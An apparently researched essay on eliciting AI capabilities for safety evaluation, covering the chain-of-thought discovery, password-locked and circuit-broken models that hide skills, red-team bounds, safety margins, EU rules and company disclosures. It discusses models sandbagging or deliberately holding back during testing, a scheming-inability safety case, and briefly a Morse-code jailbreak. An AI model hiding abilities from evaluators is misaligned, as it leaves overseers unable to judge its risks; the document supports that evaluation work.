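OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, and Wei and colleagues published theirs on chain of thought in January 2022. In his note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Andy Matuschak counts 19 months between the two. He worries that, because people took that long to learn that a publicly released model was "much more capable than we'd thought", it may be impossible to evaluate models reliably before release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says such late discoveries are common. In its example, researchers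 noticed only after a system's release that it consistently gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code.

In the GPT-3 case, hobbyists knew the method long before 2022. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* dates the discovery to July 2020, about a month after OpenAI let the first users in. Academic groups then rediscovered it several times under names such as "scratchpad". Most of the 20 months therefore passed between the discovery and its first careful measurement, and an evaluator who read the AI Dungeon forums could have heard of the method within weeks. But this is little help to anyone who must test a model before release. OpenAI's own paper had reported that GPT-3 failed at most multiplication problems, and it was outside users who got the model to work through them.

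The models also changed in the meantime, and the most quoted scores come from a later model, text-davinci-002. Kojima and colleagues tested the original model too, using arithmetic problems from MultiArith.

| Prompt | Original GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3% | 17.7% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 19.0% | 78.7% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 8.1% | 33.7% |
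| Eight examples with reasoning | 44.3% | 93.0% |

Examples with reasoning raised the original model's score by 36 points. If OpenAI had left that model unchanged since 2020, it had a large ability from the start that OpenAI's published method, which used examples with answers only, had missed. But the gains were larger on the later model, text-davinci-002. Adding reasoning to the examples raised its score by 59 points, and the single sentence raised it by 61, compared with only 16 on the original. The famous figures therefore overstate what testers overlooked in 2020, because some of the gain came from OpenAI's later training.

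A tester could also have tried the right method and dropped it. The version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters scored 6.3% when given examples with reasoning and 4.0% when given examples without it, so an experiment on a smaller, cheaper model would have looked like a failure. Gwern's explanation is that a model that gets each step right with probability P solves a problem of n steps with probability Pⁿ. For five steps, that is 95% when P is 0.99 and 59% when P is 0.9, but only 3% when P is 0.5, so writing out the steps helps little until a model can do most of them.

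The missing step was testing the idea, not finding the right words. Kojima and colleagues tried nine phrases that encouraged reasoning on text-davinci-002, and all nine scored between 45.7% and 78.7%. Seven irrelevant or misleading phrases, such as "Abrakadabra!", scored between 9.3% and 18.8%. The phrase about splitting a problem into steps scored 72.2%. Reynolds and McDonell had printed that phrase in February 2021 without testing it on a set of problems. An evaluator who wants to avoid the same oversight should probably spend less time refining one kind of prompt and more time trying different kinds.

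This is only one case, and people remember it because the discovery was major. Any such history leaves out abilities that nobody has found yet, so it can't show how long discovery usually takes, let alone the longest it could take. GPT-3 also wasn't in wide public use at first. A trick as general as step-by-step reasoning would probably become known sooner among users of a modern chatbot, but a narrow and dangerous ability might not, because few users would look for it and those who found it might keep quiet.

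### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Since nobody can try every prompt, evaluators also train the model briefly on correct answers to the task, which is called fine-tuning. If the model has an ability that prompts failed to bring out, a little training should raise its score sharply, so if the score barely moves, the model probably lacks the ability. It is hard to know how often this test works, because researchers know of only a few abilities that a model had but ordinary prompts missed.

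Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models. In one experiment, they took an open 7-billion-parameter model that was good at programming and trained it to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to copy the poor answers of a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the skill without the password. They did the same for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and "critiques", which explain what is wrong with a piece of code.

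| What the testers had | What they recovered |
|---|---|
| A few excellent answers | Nearly all the skill in programming and mathematics, often most of it from a single answer; clearly less than all in critiques |
| Excellent answers to multiple-choice questions | Most of the skill, but only with a few hundred answers |
| Answers from a mediocre model | Part of the skill, however many answers they used |
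| No good answers, but a way to mark the model's own | Most of the skill in programming and critiques; much less in mathematics |

The last row refers to reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen good answers that the model already gives sometimes. The locked model hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward, because it was copying a model that was very bad at mathematics.

Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for skills relevant to weapons and hacking by training it on answers from an earlier Claude. Given the result for mediocre answers, Greenblatt and colleagues point out that such a test may underestimate what the newer model can do. The problem gets worse as models overtake the people who write the examples. Redwood Research adds that even good human answers can be poor training examples, because agents do best with their own methods. On the RE-Bench research tasks, for instance,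 agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did.

Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. That is encouraging for an evaluator who can't write examples of every dangerous task. But training on a subject in which the model had never underperformed did little, so the examples have to come from tasks on which it does underperform. Very small models trained from the start to hide a skill also needed two to four times as many examples as models trained to hide it later.

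A follow-up paper from November 2026 is less encouraging about training. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues) used two kinds of locked model from *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025). One kind was password-locked in the usual way. The other, called "circuit-broken", had extra training meant to make its internal states differ whenever the password was missing, so that the skill would be harder to recover. The table gives accuracy after each attempt to recover the skill.

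| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Tester writes the first words of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Training the whole model on four examples | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Training selected parts on four examples | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

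On the ordinary locked models, training the whole model recovered little of the hidden skill, and putting examples in the prompt did about 30 points better. On the circuit-broken base model, training the whole model did better than putting examples in the prompt. Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, in the last row, was the most consistent, though it was not the best for every model. A real evaluator would not know how an ability had been hidden, and so could not know which method to trust. The safest course is to try several methods and believe the highest score.

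The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Niyigaba and colleagues used multiple-choice tests, which Greenblatt and colleagues had already found need hundreds of examples, so four examples were probably too few. Results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points over five runs of full training on the locked base model. One failed training run is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

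In every planted-ability test, the researchers know what the model can do because they hold the password. Redwood Research notes that nobody can build such a test for an ability whose ceiling nobody has seen, and more examples won't remove that limit. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models to be good at the task before hiding the skill, which may have made it easier to bring out than an ability that arose by itself. And a password stands in for a lucky prompt, not for the tools, larger budgets and longer training that produced the biggest gains in other experiments.

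A model that deliberately held back during testing could defeat any of these methods. For this reason, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes that testing a model's behaviour gives no upper bound on what it can do unless the model cooperates.

### When testers can stand in for users

Redwood Research offers a way to bound what people could do with a model without knowing everything the model can do. The evaluator hires a "red team" to act as the people who might misuse it. If the team is at least as capable as those people and still can't get the model to do the dangerous task, those people probably can't either.

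Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors are likely to outnumber the terrorists, and each is probably more skilled. So the evaluator has to compare the two groups' labour and skill, which is much easier than searching every possible prompt. The contractors may overlook one of the model's abilities, but that matters less if the terrorists would overlook it too.

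Developers don't always supply the numbers needed for this comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether their elicitation matches the effort of likely attackers. One framework scored 75% on this criterion for promising to extrapolate its resources "to those available to actors in threat models" and for listing methods such as fine-tuning and prompt optimisation. The graders wanted to know what resources the company thought attackers had and how much compute it used for the training.

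Redwood's argument holds for a fixed model in fixed conditions, and conditions change. If E(t) is the collection of set-ups that people know how to build at time t, and S(e) is again the score under set-up e, the best score anyone can reach is

B(t) = max { S(e) : e in E(t) }.

People rarely forget a useful method, so B(t) stays level or rises. A team that tests the model today can at best measure B(0).

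This is manageable if the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can repeat the test every few months with the latest methods and restrict the model if the result gets worse, so each result only has to stay valid until the next test. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights on its own servers, so once it heard about step-by-step reasoning, it could have measured the ability and changed who had access.

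Once the weights are public, or a thief has copied them, the developer can repeat the test but can no longer act on the result, so the original result has to hold for as long as anyone might want to use the model. The red team of 100 also stops being a fair substitute for attackers, because a terrorist in two years' time may have little skill but can download any scaffold or training method that thousands of researchers have published by then. Redwood doubts that any developer could assemble a team to match "the entirety of the ML research community".

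A developer who plans to publish weights can try to forecast how much the methods will improve. Old models also lose some of their appeal to criminals as better ones come out, which roughly limits how far ahead the developer must forecast. Neither is as good a safeguard as being able to withdraw the model.

### What a failed search is worth

A failed search still has some value as evidence. Developers put great effort into training, and they have strong commercial reasons to bring out what a model can do, at least in areas that earn money, such as programming. METR's improvements to GPT-4 added little after OpenAI's training. On this view, a competent developer will already have found the easy gains, and if another skilled team then finds nothing, there is probably not much left to find.

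The argument is strongest for tasks like those developers train models on, where a program can check the answer. It is weaker for messy work that is hard to mark, which developers have had less chance to train for. It also applies better to prompts than to token budgets and scaffolds, which still brought large gains for AISI's cyber agents and GPT-6 Astra. A tester who has tried a thousand prompts on a small token budget has shown only that returns to prompts are diminishing, and a larger budget or a different scaffold might still bring gains.

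Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much a failed search should change an evaluator's mind. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the model has the ability, and d the probability that the search would find it if it were there. Assume that the search never reports an ability that is absent. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the model has the ability anyway is

p(1 − d) / [ p(1 − d) + (1 − p) ].

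Suppose that p is 20%. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Search that found nothing | Chance of finding the ability if present | Probability that the model has it |
|---|---|---|
| No search yet | – | 20% |
| An afternoon of prompting | 30% | 15% |
| A skilled team with tools, a large budget and training | 80% | 4.8% |
| Two such teams, working independently | 96% | 1.0% |
| Two such teams, the second mostly repeating the first | 82% | 4.3% |

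The afternoon of prompting hardly changes the probability, while the skilled team's failure cuts it by about three-quarters. Many published claims about what models can't do are based on no more than an afternoon of prompting. *Frontier Lag* argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't state how the tester elicited them is really a claim about one testing configuration.

The last two rows differ only in whether the second team tried anything new. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a real case of this problem. Google DeepMind had argued that a model could not secretly work against its developers, based partly on five tests of stealth. The outside reviewers thought that only two of the five tests gave meaningful support, and that several overlapped too much to count as independent.

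The hardest number to obtain is d. A team can make a first estimate from planted abilities. If it recovers 8 out of 10, its d might be about 80%, but with only ten trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. Across that range, the probability that the model still has the ability could be anywhere from less than 1% to 12%. Natural abilities may also be harder to find than planted ones, in which case even 80% is too high an estimate of d.

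Some abilities may need a method that nobody has invented yet, just as nobody had invented step-by-step reasoning before July 2020. If one hidden ability in twenty needs such a method, d cannot exceed 95% however much the evaluator spends, and the probability in this example cannot fall below 1.2%. A developer that keeps control of its model can test it again once someone invents the method, but one that plans to publish the weights has to decide before release whether 1.2% is low enough.

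## How to estimate what a model could do

An evaluator can't prove that a model lacks an ability, but still has to report an estimate. It could be the score from one standard set-up, the range of scores across many prompts, the best score within a stated budget, or a curve of performance against spending. These can differ by tens of points for the same model, and they suit different decisions.

### What to report

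In a standard set-up, every model gets the same prompt, tools and budget. This is cheap and repeatable, and it works well for comparing many models or tracking progress over several years. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on behalf of the network's ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. It recommends always marking answers the same way, but standardising prompts only when that fits the purpose of the test. A prompt that works badly on a model "tells you little about what that model could do" with a better one.

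Testing with standard prompts can also put models in the wrong order. In *Optimization before Evaluation* (2025), Sadjoli and colleagues found that rankings changed considerably once they had optimised the prompt for each model separately. A company that intends to optimise its prompts should do so before it chooses a model.

The range of a model's scores over many prompts shows how much its performance depends on wording. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi et al., 2024) proposed testing models on many paraphrases of each instruction, then summarizing the scores according to who will use them. The average is useful to developers of general-purpose models, whose users will all write differently, while the maximum is more useful to someone building a single product, who can pick the best prompt and keep it.

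Testing 100 prompts in full would take 100 times as much compute as testing one. PromptEval, a method from 2024, runs only a sample of the prompt and question pairs. It uses the results to estimate how hard each question is and how well each prompt works, then predicts the missing results from those estimates. On the MMLU benchmark, it estimated the spread of scores over 100 prompts with about as much compute as testing two prompts in full. For a strong model, though, that spread is often only a few points, and it leaves out whatever the model could do with better tools or more tokens.

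The best result under a stated budget comes closest to what a company needs for a safety decision, because the company can compare it directly with a threshold. It is a poor way to rank different companies' models, because a high score may reflect the testers' effort as much as the model's ability.

### Scores that depend on spending

Brown and AISI both want evaluators to publish curves, and a July 2026 note from METR describes several ways to summarise one. The invented example below shows why the choice of summary matters.

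| Spending per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 45% |
| $10 | 50% | 48% |
| $100 | 60% | 51% |

Model B scores higher at $1 and model A at $10, so the ranking depends on the budget chosen. An evaluator could instead fix the score and compare the cost of reaching it. If scores rise smoothly between the rows, A needs $10 to reach 50% and B needs about $46. The evaluator could also report the gain from each tenfold increase in spending, which is 10 points for A and 3 for B.

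METR also describes a measure that subtracts the cost of running the model from the value of its work. Suppose each solved task is worth $20 to a company. If the company spends $1 per task, it earns an average of $8 after costs with B and $7 with A. At $10 per task, it makes no profit with either. The company should buy B, but someone concerned about an attacker willing to spend $100 should worry more about A.

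For research tasks, METR's expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the model still does at least as well as a person given the same money. This measure has the advantage of using the whole curve, but it has no finite value if the model beats people at every budget. METR's note doesn't recommend any single measure for general use.

A curve also stays useful for longer than a single score. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, warns that safety assessments made at a fixed budget go out of date when people let models reason for longer. If the price of tokens fell by 90%, $10 would buy what $100 buys now. A reader could see from the table that A's score at $10 would rise from 50% to about 60%, but could not work that out from the original score alone.

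An evaluator can measure the curve by recording an agent's progress at several points in one long run, or by starting separate runs with different budgets. METR points out that the results may differ, because an agent that expects to work for a week will plan differently from one that expects to work for a day. Ideally the evaluator tells the agent its budget and how it will be scored.

### Whose resources to assume

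Before testing a dangerous ability, an evaluator should write down who might misuse it. AISI notes that such people differ in their skill at elicitation, in how much computation they can afford, and in their knowledge of the subject, which they need both to write good prompts and to judge the answers. The evaluator might assume a chemistry graduate with $1,000, two months and no programming experience. Writing this down first makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result as unrealistic.

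Committing to a plan in advance also helps. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for evaluating AI systems, requires evaluators to register their plans before they collect results. Under AISI's similar checklist, researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a small pilot study, and report the methods that failed as well as those that worked. Without the failures, readers can't tell how many prompts a team tried.

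The tasks then need dividing. METR uses one set for development and another for the final test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests three sets as a starting point:

- **Exploratory set**, 2 to 5 tasks, for trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves.
- **Tuning set**, 70% to 80% of the tasks, for choosing prompts and settings.
- **Evaluation set**, 20% to 30% of the tasks, for the score in the report.

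Nobody should look at the evaluation set during tuning. The network calls using the same tasks for tuning and evaluation "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". Evaluators can also use the exploratory set to check for a faulty copy of the model. Companies that host models may compress them or configure them badly, so an evaluator whose first results fall well short of the developer's published ones should find out why before going on.

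### Reading the failures

Evaluators following METR's 2024 guidelines spend most of their effort reading what the model did when it failed. They first give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, and the best available scaffold. They then run it on the development tasks and sort the failures into three groups.

| Type of failure | Example | On development tasks | On test tasks |
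|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits its answer unchecked, with plenty of tokens left | Fix | Fix |
| Real | The agent misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix | Leave |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix, or decide to correct by hand | Leave, unless the evaluator decided to correct it by hand |

Tradeoffs need their own group because the obvious fix may worsen results on other tasks. For example, an agent told to hurry would finish more of the long tasks but make more mistakes on the delicate ones.

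METR suggests that a failure caused by a model's habits is more likely to be spurious if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it, and if it keeps happening in the same direction. An agent that always underestimates how hard a task is has a bad habit that a line in the prompt might fix, whereas one that errs in both directions probably has poor judgement.

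The evaluator works through the development tasks repeatedly until no spurious failures remain and either all major causes of failure or the five most important have been dealt with. If a spurious failure then appears in the final test, METR allows the evaluator to fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. The aim is to estimate what moderate effort would achieve without making all of that effort. Counting the failure as a success is the riskiest option, because an agent that refused a task might also have got it wrong. Rerunning the task is safer when that is practical.

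Several patterns should make an evaluator suspicious of a result. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests a badly built agent. Six runs of one task that score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 may mean that the instructions are ambiguous or that a lucky guess earns most of the marks. A much higher score on development tasks than on test tasks suggests that the prompt or scaffold fits the development tasks too closely. If the total falls after the evaluator discards or repeats some runs, METR treats the drop as evidence of gaming. An outsider can check much of this by reading the records of failed runs.

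METR wrote on its resources page that it hoped a small, experienced team could do all this in a month, though it acknowledged that the work is labour-intensive.

### Raising the budget until the score stops rising

Once the obvious faults are gone, the evaluator raises the token budget until extra tokens stop helping. It is partly disputed whether that point exists. MIRI found that performance eventually levelled off for models from every period it examined, but some of AISI's cyber agents were still improving at the largest budgets.

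AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model can still solve harder tasks as its token budget grows. A lack of improvement at small budgets can be misleading. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who raised the budget from 5 million to 20 million tokens would have seen no completed attacks at either budget and might have stopped there.

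Chance can also hide a gain. On a test of 100 tasks, if doubling the budget really adds 3 points, the scores can easily show no improvement. An evaluator who runs out of money before the curve clearly flattens should report the last score as a lower bound, along with the budget.

### The luck of the best prompt

The best of several equally good prompts looks better than it is, and the size of the error can be calculated. Suppose a tester tries 12 prompts on 100 tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 41%. The standard error of each score, which measures how far it typically strays by chance, is

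√(0.41 × 0.59 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or about 4.9 points. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest of 12 scores will on average be about 1.63 standard errors above the true rate. The winning prompt will therefore score about

41 + 1.63 × 4.9 ≈ 49%.

The tester appears to have gained 8 points from better wording, but the whole gain is luck. This apparent gain grows as the tester tries more prompts and shrinks as the tester uses more tasks.

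| Equally good prompts tried | Expected best score, 100 tasks | Expected best score, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 5 | 47% | 44% |
| 12 | 49% | 45% |
| 100 | 53% | 47% |

Testers usually run every prompt on the same tasks, so the errors are not independent. If the tasks are easy, all the scores rise together. When the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain from picking the best-scoring prompt is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the best of the 12 prompts would score about 47% instead of 49%. The tester still could not tell from these scores whether the tasks were unusually easy.

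The tester then runs the winning prompt on 300 new tasks, and the model solves 126 of them, or 42%, with a standard error of about 2.8 points. The score is lower than before because it excludes most of the luck that helped the prompt win, not because the model got worse.

The network's suggested split would have made the tester's final score less precise. If the 100 development tasks had been three-quarters of the benchmark, only 33 would have remained for the final score, and its standard error would have been nearly 9 points. The network says, though, that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of tasks matters more. When a decision depends on the final score, it makes sense to keep back many more than 30 tasks for it.

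### Adding a safety margin

Suppose the company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can solve 50% of these tasks. The score of 42% is below that, but the company needs to allow for chance and for capability that its testers missed.

To allow for chance, the company can add 1.645 standard errors, or 4.7 points. If it always did this, the resulting figure would fall below the true success rate in only about 5% of tests. The allowance for missed capability is harder to choose. If a second team works independently for a month and gains 3 points, the company has some reason to use 3. It can also draw on past results, such as METR's improvements to GPT-4, which added 8 points. METR says such results can support "very approximate estimates" of what further work would achieve.

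| Figure compared with the 50% threshold | Value | Stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt on the development tasks | 49% | No |
| The same prompt on new tasks | 42% | No |
| New tasks, with 4.7 points for chance | 46.7% | No |
| The same, with 3 more points for missed capability | 49.7% | No |
| The same, with 8 more points instead of 3 | 54.7% | Yes |

The decision depends on whether 3 or 8 is the better estimate, and neither is very good. The second team may have repeated the first team's mistakes. METR's 8 points came from a 2023 model on different tasks and could have been due to chance. If the company can't improve on these estimates, the cautious choice is to add the safeguards.

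The 49% from the development tasks is 7 points above the later score because the tester tried 12 prompts. Trying 100 would probably have widened the gap without changing the model or the risk, so the 49% is not a reliable cautious estimate.

The cost of being wrong should also affect the margin. Suppose stronger safeguards would cost $5 million, and releasing a dangerous model without them would do $500 million of harm. Adding them is worthwhile if

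probability that the model is over the threshold > 5 / 500 = 1%.

An allowance that fails 5% of the time is too small for that purpose. To allow for chance alone, the company would need about 2.33 standard errors, or 6.6 points. Adding 3 points for missed capability would bring the total to 51.6% and reverse the decision. Real estimates of harm are much vaguer than this, but to do the calculation the company at least has to explain why it chose 95% and not 99%.

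The margin also has to stay large enough until the next test. METR asks evaluators to declare that their margin is enough to cover "more elicitation/scale/time", but doesn't say how large it should be. It does suggest comparing the forecast with what the model is later found to do. After doing this for several models, an evaluator could base the next margin on the errors in its past forecasts.

### What the rules require

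The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules on elicitation. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Companies may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law. The Commission's powers to enforce that law took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

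Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) must match the skills of likely misusers and use at least "state-of-the-art" elicitation, which the code defines as going beyond best practice. They must give testers enough computation for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering help to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. Testers should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is close to METR's estimate of a month. Twenty days would be too short for a model that can work on one task for weeks.

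Companies must generally have independent evaluators test the model too. They are exempt if the model is no more dangerous than an older one already judged safe, or if they look for qualified evaluators and find none. A company that relies on the comparison with an older model must allow for uncertainty with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". An outline for company frameworks on METR's website (2025), partly derived from the code, also calls for "appropriate safety margins". Neither phrase specifies how wide the margin should be, such as 3 points or 8.

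American state laws have so far focused on disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, cites laws in California, New York and Illinois that require large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly audit of whether developers have met their obligations, though auditors can hold a developer to commitments about elicitation only if it has made them.

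### What companies report

The index compares what nine companies had disclosed about elicitation by 3 June 2026. The table covers the main methods the index lists for each company's leading model at the time.

| Company and model | More attempts or longer reasoning | Tools and scaffolds | Version with fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
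| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

This is some improvement on the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025), in which five of eight companies, including Meta and xAI, had reported nothing. Both documents record what companies disclosed, so a company with no entry may have done the work without describing it. For the 2026 models, the institute lists nothing about training a model on the dangerous task itself or using software to search for better prompts, though both can raise scores considerably.

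The companies also count successes differently. In cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported the success rate of a single attempt, using ten trials per challenge. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded, and Meta reported results for one to 30 attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each challenge on any attempt, and the attempts are independent, it would score 10% with one attempt, 72% with 12 and 96% with 30. A reader who didn't know how many attempts each company allowed could mistake this for a large difference in ability.

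*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* more broadly accuses OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of eliciting too little, disclosing too little for outsiders to judge how much they missed, and not explaining why their often impressive results indicate safety. The index suggests that companies now disclose more about their methods, but a list of methods doesn't show how much each one raised the score, which an outsider would need to know to estimate a margin. The Canadian government's guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, sets a reasonable standard, which is to share enough for readers to understand a result, trust it and use it responsibly.

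A margin can change a decision only if there is a measurable threshold to add it to, and many of the companies' safety frameworks don't have one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 companies on 65 criteria, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores were to be expected, because the grading standards came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. But a company that matched its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

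Several companies deal with the uncertainty by adding safeguards before they are sure a model needs them. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack, so it treated the model as high-risk and released it with protections. Anthropic found it hard to tell whether Claude Opus 4.7 had passed its threshold for help with known weapons and also chose stronger protections. Google DeepMind uses an "alert threshold" alongside each level of dangerous capability, which seems to serve as a safety margin. These policies are sensible where the safeguards are affordable. They help less when a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because users can then remove the safeguards.

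A company can also become less confident without a change in its test scores. In its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". METR's outside tests had been consistent with Anthropic's assessment of the models. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

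### When testers try too hard

Too much elicitation also causes problems, starting with false alarms. In the 12-prompt example, a single prompt with a true success rate of 41% would reach the 50% threshold by luck about 4% of the time. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the 12 would reach it about 40% of the time. A company that used the development score would often restrict a model unnecessarily, perhaps keeping it from biologists who could use it to study diseases. After a few such mistakes, its managers might stop taking the tests seriously.

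METR warns that its procedure gives too high an estimate if evaluators wrongly classify failures as spurious. It also worries that a company could dismiss inconvenient successes as flukes. METR therefore recommends changing and rerunning a task only if there is a clear bug, or if people find the task much easier than before.

The evaluator's methods can also be unrealistic for the person they have in mind. Counting the best of 30 attempts is reasonable for someone breaking into a computer, who can try each attack and see whether it works. It makes less sense for someone following instructions to make a pathogen, who may have no safe way to test 30 versions and no idea which is right. Training the model on expert solutions may teach it something the user would never have got from the original model.

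Methods that are unrealistic for an amateur may be routine for a government. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that elicitation sometimes only needs to reach the level of capability that matters to the question, rather than the model's upper limit. An evaluator considering several kinds of user can report a score for each, along with the budget, methods and number of attempts.
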